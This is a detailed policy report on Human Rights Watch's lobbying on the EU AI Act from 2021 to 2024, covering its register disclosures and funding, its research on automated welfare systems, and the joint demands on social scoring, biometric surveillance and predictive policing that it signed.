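# Human Rights Watch's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

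## Who lobbies for Human Rights Watch in Brussels, and what does the EU register disclose?

Human Rights Watch is a non-governmental organisation based in New York. Its researchers investigate abuses around the world, and its advocates use the findings to press governments, armed groups and companies to change their conduct. It employs roughly 450 people, according to its own undated description in On Think Tanks' *Human Rights Watch*. From 2021 to 2024, some of them sought stronger protection for fundamental rights in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). Human Rights Watch published its own research on automated welfare systems, but on surveillance, accountability and redress it mostly signed joint statements with other groups.

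EU rules treat Human Rights Watch's advocacy on the AI Act as lobbying. A charity that writes to a member of the European Parliament about a draft law comes under the same register as a car maker that does so.

### The AI Act, from proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, with stricter rules for higher levels.

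The top category was prohibited practices, a short list in Article 5 of uses that the law bans, subject to any exceptions in the article. The list included social scoring, so public authorities could not rate people by their behaviour or personal characteristics where the rating led to unjustifiably worse treatment. It also included some remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The draft banned the police from doing this live ("real-time") in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child, but did not ban identification from recordings ("post").

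High-risk systems came below these. The Act allows them only if providers and deployers meet set duties, such as risk management and human oversight. An annex listed eight areas, including hiring, education, policing, border control and access to public benefits. For a third group, such as chatbots and deepfakes, the draft required little more than telling people what they were dealing with, and it set no requirements for other systems.

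Much of the later argument is about which duties fall on providers and which on deployers. A provider develops an AI system or has it developed, as a firm that sells fraud-scoring software does. A deployer uses the system, as a benefits office running that software does. The 2021 draft called deployers "users", which is confusing because the person whose benefits are at stake doesn't use the software. The draft placed most of the duties on providers and in most cases let them check their own compliance. It did not require a benefits office to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is a deployer's written assessment, made before use, of how a high-risk system may affect people's rights.

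The European Parliament, whose members voters elect directly, and the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, also had to agree to the law. Each wrote its own version. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. The two then negotiated a single text with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led for Parliament, while "shadow rapporteurs" followed the file for the other political groups. The negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after three days of talks. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages after that.

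Until June 2023, outside groups could read official drafts and suggest amendments. During the trilogues, they had to rely on leaked texts and contacts among the negotiators.

### Who pays for Human Rights Watch

Private individuals and foundations fund Human Rights Watch, according to its *Financials*. It does not accept money from governments, government foundations or officials, or from relatives or other go-betweens who appear to give on a government's behalf.

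As a tax-exempt body in the United States it files a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authority. ProPublica's *Human Rights Watch Inc*, a page in the American news organisation's database of non-profits, gives these figures for the years that overlap with the AI Act:

| Year to June | Revenue | Contributions as share of revenue | Expenses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $96.7m | 86.3% | $83.6m | +$13.1m |
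| 2022 | $93.5m | 89.0% | $92.2m | +$1.3m |
| 2023 | $94.2m | 90.9% | $101.5m | −$7.3m |
| 2024 | $77.7m | 88.5% | $107.8m | −$30.1m |

Human Rights Watch's spending grew while its income stalled and then fell. By June 2024 it was drawing heavily on reserves, though it still held net assets of $196.4 million. These totals cover its work worldwide, so they do not show what it spent in Brussels or on the AI Act. They also come with a delay. The finance chief signed Human Rights Watch's *Form 990* (2024), which covers the year to June 2023, on 15 May 2024, two months after Parliament's final vote on the Act.

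### The Brussels office and the technology researchers

Human Rights Watch deals with the EU through its Brussels office and its staff in national capitals, according to its regional page, *European Union*. Philippe Dam has been EU director since November 2022. According to his staff page, *Philippe Dam*, his job covers the Commission, the Council, the Parliament and the EU's diplomatic service, but its subject is the EU's "human rights foreign policy".

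The AI Act regulates products and public services inside the EU, so it is not foreign policy. Dam also took up the post about a year and a half after the Commission's proposal, weeks before the Council settled its position. ProPublica's extract of the tax return for the year to June 2019 lists Lotte Leicht as director of EU advocacy. The extracts for 2020 to 2024 list no EU director, but such returns name only officers, board members and the best-paid staff, so a director could have been left out. Throughout those years, Bruno Stagno Ugarte headed the organisation's advocacy worldwide, a post above the Brussels office.

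The office's recent output fits the foreign-policy remit. In October and November 2026, Human Rights Watch pressed the EU over relations with Syria, a visit by Vietnam's leader and a summit with the Gulf states. One item from the same weeks, a call for tighter controls on exports of surveillance technology, concerns both foreign policy and technology.

Human Rights Watch's technology researchers provided its expertise on the AI Act. Amos Toh, then its senior researcher on artificial intelligence and human rights, spoke for it publicly in November 2021 when it criticised the draft's treatment of welfare systems. Researchers like Toh probably supplied the analysis and demands, while the Brussels staff supplied the contacts. This is an inference from job titles and publications, and no record of meetings confirms it.

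### What the register asks of an NGO

The Transparency Register is the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its laws and policies. Its current rules come from an agreement between Parliament, the Council and the Commission that took effect on 1 July 2021, ten weeks after the AI Act proposal. Registration is formally voluntary, but organisations need it to meet commissioners or members of their private offices ("cabinets"), to get long-term access passes to Parliament and to speak at its committee hearings.

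The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, revised for the register's relaunch on 2 April 2024, define lobbying to include meetings, campaigns, position papers, open letters and research, if they aim to influence EU policy. Human Rights Watch's work on the AI Act, which consisted of its own publications and joint statements, therefore falls within the definition.

An organisation with branches in several countries registers once for all of them. It must name the particular laws it is trying to influence, such as the AI Act, rather than a general area like digital policy. It declares how many people lobby for it and what share of their time this takes, and the system converts the answer into full-time equivalents. It also lists the networks it belongs to. The register adds the organisation's contributions to Commission consultations and its meetings with commissioners, members of their cabinets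 and directors-general, who head the Commission's departments. The organisation supplies everything else. A secretariat checks the entries and can suspend or remove an organisation that breaks the code of conduct.

Companies on the EU register estimate what they spend on EU lobbying. NGOs and other bodies that represent no commercial interests instead declare their whole budget, their main types of funding, and the name of any contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of that budget. These bodies used to declare a lobbying budget too, but they have not had to since 20 September 2021, five months after the AI Act was proposed. The change is recorded on LobbyFacts, a database that two groups campaigning on lobbying transparency, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, build from the official data.

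The figures are easy to misread because an NGO's budget for all its work worldwide can be far larger than a technology company's lobbying budget. The anti-corruption group Transparency International EU warns in its Integrity Watch EU tool *Lobbyists* that such comparisons are now "factually misleading".

Under the 10% threshold, the bigger the organisation, the fewer donors it has to name. If Human Rights Watch declared its worldwide accounts, a single donor could have given it more than $7 million in the year to June 2024 without reaching 10% of either income or spending. The smaller International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), based in Paris, had a budget of €9.5 million in 2022, so it had to name any donor who gave more than about €953,000. LobbyFacts' *International Federation for Human Rights* lists the European Commission, which gave €2.3 million, and the French and Swedish development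 agencies.

The German parliament's lobbying register has different disclosure rules from the EU's. Human Rights Watch has a separate German association, and its register entry, Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2023), gives a lobbying budget of €150,001 to €160,000 for July 2021 to June 2022 and names two employees who lobbied. It also lists eleven gifts under the heading for donations above €20,000, worth between €1.05 million and €1.16 million in total, and identifies all but one of the donors. The association reported no public grants above €20,000, in line with the organisation's policy on government funding. Four of the donors are ordinary limited companies, including a maker of hydraulic equipment. This may conflict with the claim in On Think Tanks' entry that Human Rights Watch refuses "corporate ties", depending on what counts as a tie. The German entry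 links none of the gifts to AI or to any EU law.

The German figures cover lobbying of the federal parliament and government by an association with five members, so they cannot substitute for figures on Human Rights Watch's lobbying in Brussels.

### What the public records hold on Human Rights Watch

A search by name did not find Human Rights Watch's own entry in the EU register, so this section omits its registration number, date of first registration, declared staff, Parliament passes, budget, funders and listed files.

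Human Rights Watch was registered as recently as 2025, according to MP of the Week's *Bernard GUETTA* (2026), a third-party copy of the meetings declared by a French liberal member of the European Parliament. It marks the organisation as registered at two meetings that year, one in April about Uyghur refugees in Thailand and American human rights policy, and one in June for a briefing on China.

LobbyFacts' list of FIDH's meetings includes three older ones with Human Rights Watch as a fellow guest. Two were round tables on fundamental rights on 9 January 2015, one with Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's first vice-president, and the other with Věra Jourová, then the justice commissioner. The third, on 26 January 2017, was with Timmermans and covered fundamental rights and the rule of law. Human Rights Watch evidently had access to senior commissioners on matters inside the EU, but all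 three meetings took place years before the AI Act, and none concerned AI.

FIDH's entry also shows roughly what a complete one looks like, though Human Rights Watch's numbers could be quite different. As of April 2024, the federation declared seven lobbyists, three full-time, one half-time and three at a quarter of their hours, or 4.25 full-time equivalents. All seven held Parliament passes. The entry listed 27 high-level Commission meetings since November 2014, mostly on foreign policy, the rule of law and corporate responsibility. None had AI as its stated subject.

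### Contacts that went unrecorded from 2021 to 2024

Even a complete register entry would omit most of the contacts that matter in making a technical law. While the institutions negotiated the AI Act, the Commission published meetings only for commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. Lower-ranking officials draft articles and prepare the Commission's line for trilogues, and the register did not record any talks they held with Human Rights Watch or Google. In December 2024, after the Act was in force, the Commission decided to publish the meetings of managers below director-general as well, but the decision did not cover meetings held during the AI Act negotiations. *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025) announced that Integrity Watch, which by then covered nearly 13,000 registered organisations, had added the newly published meetings.

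LobbyFacts' *Avaaz Foundation*, the entry for an online campaigning group, records a high-level meeting on AI on 5 December 2023, the day before the last round of trilogue talks began. The register could therefore show an NGO's contact at the decisive moment, provided the NGO met officials at that level.

Parliament's own rules required rapporteurs, shadow rapporteurs and committee chairs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, and from November 2023 they required this of all members. In principle, these disclosures should show whether Human Rights Watch met Benifei, Tudorache or the shadow rapporteurs. No such published meeting has come to light, but that is weak evidence that none took place. Members may still meet organisations that are not in the register, and their meeting logs cannot be matched to it consistently, as Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU’s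 ear* (2026) points out. The copied records in which Human Rights Watch does appear start in July 2024, when a newly elected Parliament took its seats.

Lobbying of the Council is even harder to trace. National governments decide whether their diplomats in Brussels must follow the register's rules, and Human Rights Watch works in national capitals as well as in Brussels. The register would not show a call to an interior ministry about facial recognition, even though such a call could have mattered more than a meeting with a commissioner.

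Under the EU Transparency Register's guidelines, unplanned encounters and answers to an institution's direct request for facts or expertise do not count as lobbying. If a negotiator's assistant called one of Human Rights Watch's technology researchers to ask how a benefits algorithm works, the conversation could have shaped an amendment without anyone having to declare it.

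## What did its welfare research find, and what did it want banned?

Human Rights Watch's most substantial publication on the AI Act is *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*, a 28-page question-and-answer report published on 10 November 2021, almost seven months after the Commission's proposal. It covers automated welfare systems in six countries and ends with a list of recommended changes to the draft.

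Most of the report's evidence was already public. Its footnotes cite court judgments, government websites, academic studies, press stories and reports by digital-rights groups, and most of the claimants it describes had already spoken to journalists. The British material is a partial exception, because Human Rights Watch had published its own investigation of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, in September 2020. The report can therefore show that certain harms happen, but it can only occasionally show how often they happen.

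Ten outside experts gave input on the report, several from groups whose findings it cites. One was Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations. She also contributed EDRi's *Artificial intelligence* (2021), which endorsed the report the day it appeared, so the endorsement was not independent.

Human Rights Watch's legal argument starts from the right to social security, which Article 34 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises. Every member state has also ratified the UN covenant that guarantees this right. The UN committee that monitors the covenant warns states against taking benefits away on irrational or discriminatory grounds.

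### Identity, eligibility and fraud

Human Rights Watch sorted the systems by stage of a welfare claim: verifying identity, determining eligibility and the amount due, and checking for fraud.

In Ireland, people who claim benefits generally need a Public Services Card. To get one, they take documents to a welfare office, where staff photograph them. Software then compares the photo with those of earlier applicants to catch anyone registering twice. The welfare department had published no accuracy figures for this software. It had suspended payments to hundreds of people who did not register, and claimed that the "vast majority" of them had left the country.

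Two of the Irish cases were serious failures caused by making a card a condition of payment, and more accurate face-matching would not have prevented them. A woman in her seventies refused to register for the card because she did not think it was compulsory. She went without her pension for 18 months, losing about €13,000 until the department restored it. A teacher who was off work for seven weeks with a broken ankle received no benefit after she could not travel to the office.

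The British identity check failed on a larger scale. The National Audit Office found in 2019 that only 38% of Universal Credit applicants managed to prove their identity through Verify, the government's online service. Many of the others had to take their documents to an unemployment office.

The French case has the best data on problems at the eligibility stage. In January 2021 the family-benefits agency, the Caisse des allocations familiales (CAF), updated its software to recalculate a housing allowance every three months from the previous twelve months' income. By June, CAF had admitted delays and errors for 1 to 2% of about six million recipients, or 60,000 to 120,000 people. One woman in Poitiers found €110 missing from her April payment and a debt of €1,400 on her account. A caseworker recognised the software error but could not correct it.

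Universal Credit's problem lay in the design of its formula, which counted the wages a person received within a calendar month. People paid every four weeks sometimes received two pay packets in one month. The formula treated this as a jump in earnings and reduced their benefit. The government chose this method because it was cheaper and easier to automate. In June 2020 an appeals court ordered a fix, but only for a limited group of claimants.

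The Dutch system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), combined records that different agencies held on a person's work, benefits, debts, education and housing, and used a secret calculation to estimate the risk of benefit or tax fraud. When it flagged someone, the responsible agency had up to two years to open an investigation. The government used it mainly in low-income neighbourhoods. On 5 February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the secrecy left people unable to challenge their scores and violated their right to privacy. The government halted SyRI two months later.

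Human Rights Watch treated job-seeker profiling separately from the three stages. Austria's employment service used age, gender, citizenship, health, work history and similar data to predict who would find a job. It then concentrated its help on people with middling prospects, reasoning that help would make little difference to people with the best or worst prospects. Researchers found that the algorithm lowered the scores of women over 30, women with childcare duties, migrants and people with disabilities. From May 2014, Poland sorted unemployed people into three groups and gave the group "distant from the labor market" very little support. The country's Constitutional Tribunal found the profiling unconstitutional because it lacked legislative approval, and the government dropped the tool in December 2019.

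Dutch and Polish judges stopped two of these systems without an AI Act, though only after years of use. According to Human Rights Watch's summary of the rulings, the Dutch court objected to secrecy and the Polish court to a missing legal basis, but neither condemned scoring itself. A government can fix both problems and keep scoring.

### What the draft would have missed

The Commission's ban on social scoring by public authorities, or bodies acting for them, covered only ratings of "trustworthiness" over "a certain period of time". It also applied only if the rating led to worse treatment that was in a setting unrelated to the original data, or was unjustified or out of proportion to what the person had done. Human Rights Watch called the wording vague and impossible to apply meaningfully. ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, also asked in its *Comments on the European Proposal for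 the AI Regulation* how anyone could establish that treatment was unjustified or disproportionate.

Recital 17 added to the doubt about the ban's scope. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles, guide interpretation but impose no duties. This one, as Parltrack (2022) reproduces it, described scoring "for general purpose" by public authorities. That phrase suggests a single score used to decide whether someone may board a plane or take out a loan, whereas SyRI and the Austrian algorithm each had a narrower purpose. Human Rights Watch concluded that it was unclear whether the ban would cover either system.

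Most other welfare systems would have counted as high-risk, and Human Rights Watch mainly objected to how the duties for these systems were assigned. A benefits agency that built its own fraud-scoring tool was a provider and had to disclose when it started or stopped using the tool and let staff override errors. An agency that bought the same tool from a company was only a user and escaped most of these duties, even though a wrong score would do claimants the same harm.

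Even providers of welfare systems that used facial recognition could certify their own systems if they followed "harmonised standards", technical specifications written by private European standards bodies. Civil society's role in writing these standards was largely limited to three organisations, which represented consumers, workers and environmental interests.

National governments generally could not close these gaps, because the draft set common rules for the whole EU and barred countries from adding their own unless it expressly allowed them to. For example, the draft's public database of high-risk systems would show the countries where a product was active but not the agencies using it. A government that required sellers of job-profiling software to name the agencies they supplied could have faced the objection that the EU's lighter disclosure rules took precedence.

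The draft told providers to check their data for bias, but Human Rights Watch argued that unfairness often begins with the policy a system serves. It cited a study that found austerity was one of the main drivers of the Austrian algorithm. The responsible ministry came to see the algorithm as a way to cut budgets, and cleaner data would not have changed that purpose.

Human Rights Watch therefore asked Parliament to ban behavioural scoring that unduly restricts rights, including the right to social security. *EU Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Social Safety Net* (2021), its press release for the report, gave two examples: tools that predict benefit fraud from records of past behaviour, and tools that serve as a pretext for regressive cuts. A regulator could apply a ban to the first fairly easily, but applying it to the second would require proving a government's motives, which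 is much harder.

It also wanted the ban to cover private companies, and it called for a strong presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny benefits and a procedure for adding new practices to the prohibited list. For high-risk systems, it asked for impact assessments and a right of appeal.

Others wanted much the same on social scoring. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, called for an all-out ban at its September plenary, according to its *AI in Europe*. A civil-society declaration of 30 November 2021, posted by Amnesty International (2021), asked for a ban that covered private actors and the "harmful social profiling practices" already in use in Europe.

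### The October 2023 amendments

In early October 2023, during the trilogues, Human Rights Watch joined EDRi and the French digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net in sending the Council and Parliament proposed amendments to five parts of the law. Human Rights Watch (2023) published the amendments on 9 October.

By then, the Council had backed one of its 2021 demands, extending the social-scoring ban to private firms. Parliament's lead negotiators had also backed it, in the February 2023 compromise texts described by European Business Review. Welfare scoring was still unsettled. According to the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, legislators debated social scoring less than live facial recognition.

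In recital 17, the groups described social scoring as judging people's trustworthiness from "multiple data points" about their behaviour in many contexts, or from known or predicted personal characteristics. They kept the word "trustworthiness" there, although in 2021 Human Rights Watch had criticised the ban for relying on it.

The groups' change to Article 3 defined "development" as collecting, labelling and analysing data to train a system, and testing the system before release. This definition mattered because the groups also added development to the acts banned under Article 5. The Commission's version applied only once someone sold a scoring system, put it into service or used it. Under the groups' version, an agency would break the law as soon as it began preparing claimants' files to train one.

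The groups' central change was to add a sentence to the ban itself, Article 5(1)(c), stating that the scores it covers "include but are not limited to" those relating to education, employment, housing, public assistance benefits, health and socio-economic situation.

Recital 37 and Annex III cover AI systems that remain legal but high-risk. In their version of the recital, the groups list housing, electricity, heating, cooling and internet access among essential services, and warn that people who depend on benefits are vulnerable when a system helps to deny, reduce or reclaim those benefits. In their version of the annex, AI that assesses benefit claims without social scoring would stay high-risk, as would systems for health and life insurance, emergency dispatch and emergency patient triage.

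The groups also wanted all credit scoring classed as high-risk. Their example was SCHUFA, the German credit agency, whose scores can affect whether someone gets a lease or an internet contract. By contrast, in the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring* (2024), financial-industry representatives asked that the Act's definition of AI not disrupt existing credit scoring.

The groups argued that credit scores should be regulated rather than banned, partly because the scores use information plausibly connected to a person's finances. This distinction is awkward for them because a benefits agency can say that its own score uses information connected to benefits.

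### The French risk score under both texts

The groups' main example was a CAF system that is separate from the housing-allowance calculator and that the 2021 report had not discussed. An algorithm calculates a risk score for each claimant from the hundreds of data points CAF holds on them, and CAF uses the scores to choose whom to investigate. JURIST's *Human rights organizations issue complaint against risk-scoring algorithmic system in France* (2024) describes the system's purpose as flagging overpayments and errors.

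CAF meets the first condition in the Commission's draft because it is a public body or acts for one. It also meets the condition that the score be based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics. It is less clear whether the score measures "trustworthiness". Human Rights Watch and its partners argued that the algorithm predicts which claimants are untrustworthy, but CAF could answer that it estimates the chance of a wrong payment and does not judge anyone's character.

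The harm test is even harder to meet. CAF uses data from its own files to decide whose benefits to check, so the worse treatment does not occur in an unrelated setting. SyRI, which used education and housing records to look for tax fraud, came closer to this part of the ban. The remaining question is whether an investigation is unjustified or disproportionate. CAF would say that a check is a modest burden and protects public money, while its critics would point to who gets checked. The phrase "for general purpose" in Recital 17 also favours CAF, because the score has a single use. The system would probably stay legal as high-risk, and the three groups themselves concluded that neither the Commission's ban nor Parliament's would cover it.

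The amendment changes this mainly with the words "public assistance benefits". If the article names scores relating to benefits, CAF could no longer argue that a single-purpose welfare score falls outside the ban. The words "socio-economic situation" would rule out the same argument for a score based on income or family circumstances. Adding "development" would stop the agency from training a replacement.

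It is less certain whether CAF could still argue that its checks were proportionate. The copies of the amendment found online lack most of its main sentence, including any conditions about harm. In their written reasons, the groups call for a prohibition "in all circumstances" because they think scoring by its nature creates unfavourable treatment. On that reading, CAF could not use the proportionality defence and its score would be illegal.

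In October 2024, Amnesty International and 14 other organisations filed a complaint in the French courts to make the agency stop using the score, and ten more later joined the case before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*. Human Rights Watch was not among the original fifteen.

### The case against a wide ban

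Governments have good reason to pay benefits to the right people and keep the cost of checks down. Human Rights Watch accepted that automation can make administration more efficient, and the Austrian system began as an attempt to serve more job seekers on a stagnant budget. Claimants can also benefit, because an overpayment spotted after two months leaves them with a far smaller debt than one spotted after two years.

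The groups could counter with evidence that scores tend to single out people who are already badly off. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED found something similar in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud algorithm in March 2023. The European AI & Society Fund (2025) cites their work in a briefing that describes discrimination against women, parents, migrants and people who did not speak Dutch. The algorithm also could not distinguish an honest mistake on a form from organised crime, which weakens the claim that such tools find fraud.

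Human Rights Watch did not compare scoring with the alternatives in either document. An agency that gives up its algorithm still has to choose whom to check, and caseworkers have prejudices too. Random checks would avoid the bias but would probably catch fewer errors for the same money. Without figures on how each method performs, the evidence supports strict limits on scoring more clearly than it supports a ban.

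The groups preferred a ban because, in their view, these systems are built on mass data collection and discriminatory profiling, which no procedure can fix. The SyRI ruling supports them only in part, since the court objected to secrecy, which disclosure rules could address. But the ruling came almost six years after the Dutch law that authorised the system, and a family that depends on a benefit cannot wait that long for a safeguard to work. The case of the French caseworker who could see an error but not correct it also suggests that formal human oversight offers little protection when staff lack the power to act.

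Their broadest argument was that all social scoring should be illegal because a score that helps one person must disadvantage another. This argument is weaker, because that is true of any method for sharing out something scarce. An emergency triage system, for example, moves one patient forward by making another wait, and the same amendments left triage systems legal.

Patrick Grady raised a different objection in *Extending AI Act’s Ban on Social Scoring to the Private Sector*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. He argued that extending the ban to private firms would hurt consumers. Companies already use scores to assess borrowers and staff, remove hateful content and help customers choose a driver or a place to stay. He added that EU law, especially the Digital Services Act, already regulates such profiling.

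Much of this does not apply to the Council's version of the ban, if that version kept the Commission's conditions. A driver who loses passengers because of poor ratings is treated worse in the same setting where he earned them, and that treatment may well be proportionate. Grady's better example is the streaming platform Twitch, which bans users for offences committed offline. This applies a judgement from one part of life to another, so a ban on scoring could cover it even where most people would approve of Twitch's decision. Prohibiting scoring in all circumstances, as the groups wanted, would also put ordinary customer ratings at risk. The existing Digital Services Act governs online intermediaries, so it offers little to a tenant whom a landlord rejects because of a score.

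Human Rights Watch wanted the scoring ban to cover private firms so that agencies could not outsource harmful scoring. The Commission's draft already covered some of this outsourcing, because it applied to scoring done on a public authority's behalf. Extending the ban matters more where a company scores people for its own purposes and controls something they need, such as housing or electricity.

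## What did it demand with other groups on surveillance, accountability and redress?

Human Rights Watch made most of its demands on facial recognition, policing, migration and redress in statements it signed with dozens of other groups, sometimes more than a hundred.

### Drafters and signatories

EDRi led the coalition behind most of these statements. A few specialist organisations would write a text, and many others would sign it. When the groups criticised the final Act in April 2024, they described three years of this work in Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024).

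The groups' main text on the Commission's draft is Amnesty International's *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights*, a statement dated 30 November 2021. EDRi coordinated it, according to Computer Weekly's *Over 100 civil society groups call for changes to EU AI Act*. The ten named drafters include EDRi, Access Now (digital rights), the European Disability Forum, Fair Trials (criminal justice) and PICUM (undocumented migrants). Human Rights Watch is not among the drafters but is number 71 on the list of signatories.

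A closing note calls the statement a "baseline agreement" and adds that some signatories have more specific and extensive positions, so a signature shows that an organisation accepted the text as a minimum. The list of signatories does not show who proposed a demand, or which demands a signatory would have given up to save others. Human Rights Watch had some contact with the drafters. In August 2021, EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021) thanked Human Rights Watch researcher Amos Toh as a "conversation partner". Three months later, Human Rights Watch thanked EDRi's Sarah Chander for her advice on the welfare report.

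The November text refers to 114 organisations, but the attached list has 120 names. Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* gave the number as 115 on the day, while EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) counted EDRi and 119 others. EDRi's online list also includes a few names missing from the attached list, such as the Cities Coalition for Digital Rights. Groups most likely kept joining after the drafters had settled the wording.

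Human Rights Watch put its name to at least five joint texts on these subjects:

| Date | Text | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2021 | Letter to six EU commissioners, before the AI Act proposal | Signatory |
| 7 June 2021 | Global letter against biometric surveillance | One of six drafters |
| 30 November 2021 | Statement on the Commission's draft | Signatory |
| 1 March 2022 | Statement against predictive policing | Signatory |
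| 12 July 2023 | Statement on the trilogues | Signatory |

The social-scoring amendments of October 2023 were a different kind of work, since Human Rights Watch sent them with only two partners.

### The nine goals of November 2021

The groups' first goal was a law that officials could update. The Commission's draft let officials add systems to the high-risk list only within its eight existing areas, and it did not let them add prohibited practices. The groups wanted both lists open to additions, and healthcare and insurance included as high-risk areas.

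The next four goals concerned bans, deployers' duties, transparency and redress. Chander told Computer Weekly that the minimum was a longer list of bans, impact assessments before use, and redress for people harmed.

The last four goals were broader. The groups asked for accessibility rules for all AI systems, whatever their risk, and for published figures on the systems' energy use and emissions. They wanted private standards bodies to settle only technical questions and leave matters such as bias to lawmakers. The ninth goal combined several demands, including an end to the exemption for the EU's own large databases and more staff for regulators. The Commission had expected 1 to 25 full-time posts per country.

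The groups wanted to widen the draft's existing bans. The draft outlawed manipulative systems only if they caused or were likely to cause physical or psychological harm, and the groups asked for that condition to be removed. It also outlawed exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age or disability. The groups wanted to add others, such as poverty and migration status.

They also proposed a new ban on emotion recognition, software that claims to infer feelings from a face, a voice or other bodily data. The draft mostly required only that people be told about it. They proposed further bans on biometric categorisation, which sorts people by traits such as ethnicity or gender, and on systems that guess someone's character or beliefs from their body. In the June 2021 letter, Human Rights Watch and its fellow drafters had argued that the science behind such inferences is seriously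 flawed. This is a good reason to keep them out of police interviews, but the proposed ban on emotion recognition had no exception for medical or research uses, where a weak method can be tested safely.

Human Rights Watch also signed a separate call for a full ban on predictive policing, which estimates where crime will happen or who will commit it. EDRi announced the call in *Civil society calls on the EU to ban predictive AI systems* (2022). The 52 signatories listed in Fair Trials' *EU must ban predictive AI systems in policing and criminal justice* argued that police data reflect past discrimination, so predictions based on them send officers back to the same communities. They also argued that acting against people for predicted behaviour violates the presumption of innocence. This second argument is strong against a score attached to a named person but weaker against a map of likely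 burglaries, which identifies no suspect, so a ban on those maps has to rest mainly on the evidence of discrimination.

In January 2021, EDRi's *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021) asked for a ban or a moratorium on automated technology at borders until independent assessors had checked it against human rights standards. It cited trials of AI lie detection on people applying to enter the EU. By November 2021, the groups wanted to prohibit profiling that restricts the right to seek asylum or makes migration procedures less fair. In July 2023, they also asked for a ban on authorities using forecasting tools to stop people from migrating.

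### The biometric ban

The biometric demand also became stricter. The January 2021 letter opposed "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted" uses that can lead to mass surveillance, which left room for a properly targeted search. In November the groups asked for the draft's exceptions to be removed. In July 2023, Human Rights Watch's *EU Trilogues* (2023) called for a full ban on live and recorded remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, "by all actors, without exception".

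| | Commission's draft, April 2021 | Joint demand, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification by police | Banned, with three groups of exceptions | Banned |
| Identification from recordings | Allowed as high-risk | Banned |
| Use by companies and other public bodies | Outside the ban | Banned |
| Exceptions | Victims and missing children, terrorist threats, suspects in listed crimes | None |

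The draft's ban did not apply, for example, to a supermarket that compares shoppers' faces with a list of suspected thieves, although data-protection law did. The joint demand would have barred the shop from using the system at all. It would also have barred police from searching the previous day's footage from a railway station for a face, which the draft's ban did not cover either. Such a search can reveal where a person went and whom they met, just as a live one can.

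Human Rights Watch's own publications on the AI Act are less explicit. Its November 2021 welfare report called the police exceptions "troublingly broad" but did not recommend a ban on biometric identification. The best evidence of its reasoning is a letter it helped to draft, Statewatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021). The letter was addressed to governments everywhere and was not specifically about the AI Act. According to Access Now, more than 175 organisations, activists and researchers supported it.

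### The dispute over police exceptions

Under the draft's exceptions, police could use live identification when "strictly necessary" to find a missing child or another victim, prevent a terrorist attack, or identify a suspect in certain crimes punishable by at least three years in prison. Except in an emergency, they first needed approval from a judge or an independent authority. The case for these exceptions is that a kidnapped child may have only hours to live, and cameras can search a city's stations faster than officers can. Some governments wanted to go further, and Statewatch reported that interior ministries favoured letting private companies run such systems for the police.

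The global letter argued that no technical or legal safeguard could ever remove the threat. More accurate software would only make surveillance more effective. People might stay away from a protest if they know that cameras may identify them, even if no one is watching that day. And once a system exists, authorities have an incentive to find new uses for it. The letter cited surveillance of protesters and other civilians in countries including Russia, Uganda and England, and wrongful arrests in the United States, Argentina and Brazil.

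EDRi examined each exception. It argued that a search for one person is never really targeted, because the cameras have to scan everyone who passes. The list of crimes included forging administrative documents and trafficking endangered plants. In emergencies, police could start without approval. EDRi also pointed out that a match is only a probability, and that a Dutch court had acquitted a defendant in 2019 because a facial recognition match was not sufficient proof.

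The number of false alarms grows with the size of the crowd. If cameras scan 100,000 people in a day and wrongly flag one in a thousand, police get about 100 false alarms, even if the person they want never passes the cameras. This is a serious objection to arresting people based on a match. It matters less in the search for a child, where an officer can often clear up a false alarm by looking.

In its own letter of June 2021, Amnesty International (2021) raised the objection that best fits all three exceptions. It argued that even limited police use requires buying and installing the technology, which creates a risk of misuse. A city that wants to use face-matching cameras to find a missing child must install them before the child disappears. Once they are there, whether the law's limits hold depends on the officials who run them and the judges who supervise them.

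Whether to accept a total ban therefore depends largely on how much one trusts those limits to hold. The global letter gives examples of police and companies abusing the technology, but few involve a system in which a court approves each search for a named person. The letter also asserts that the harm would "always" outweigh any benefit, without estimating how many victims or attackers such searches find. The evidence makes a good case for a shorter list of crimes and for strict control of searches of recorded footage. The argument for refusing a search for a kidnapped child depends on predicting that governments will not stop there, which is plausible but harder to prove.

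### Impact assessments, registration and complaints

The November 2021 statement called for shifting more responsibility to deployers for systems that stayed legal. Before using any high-risk system, a deployer would have to identify the groups the system was likely to affect and assess the consequences for their rights, for disabled people's access and for the environment. The deployer would also have to check that the system complied with the Act.

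Human Rights Watch had published a more detailed version of this demand twenty days earlier, in its welfare report:

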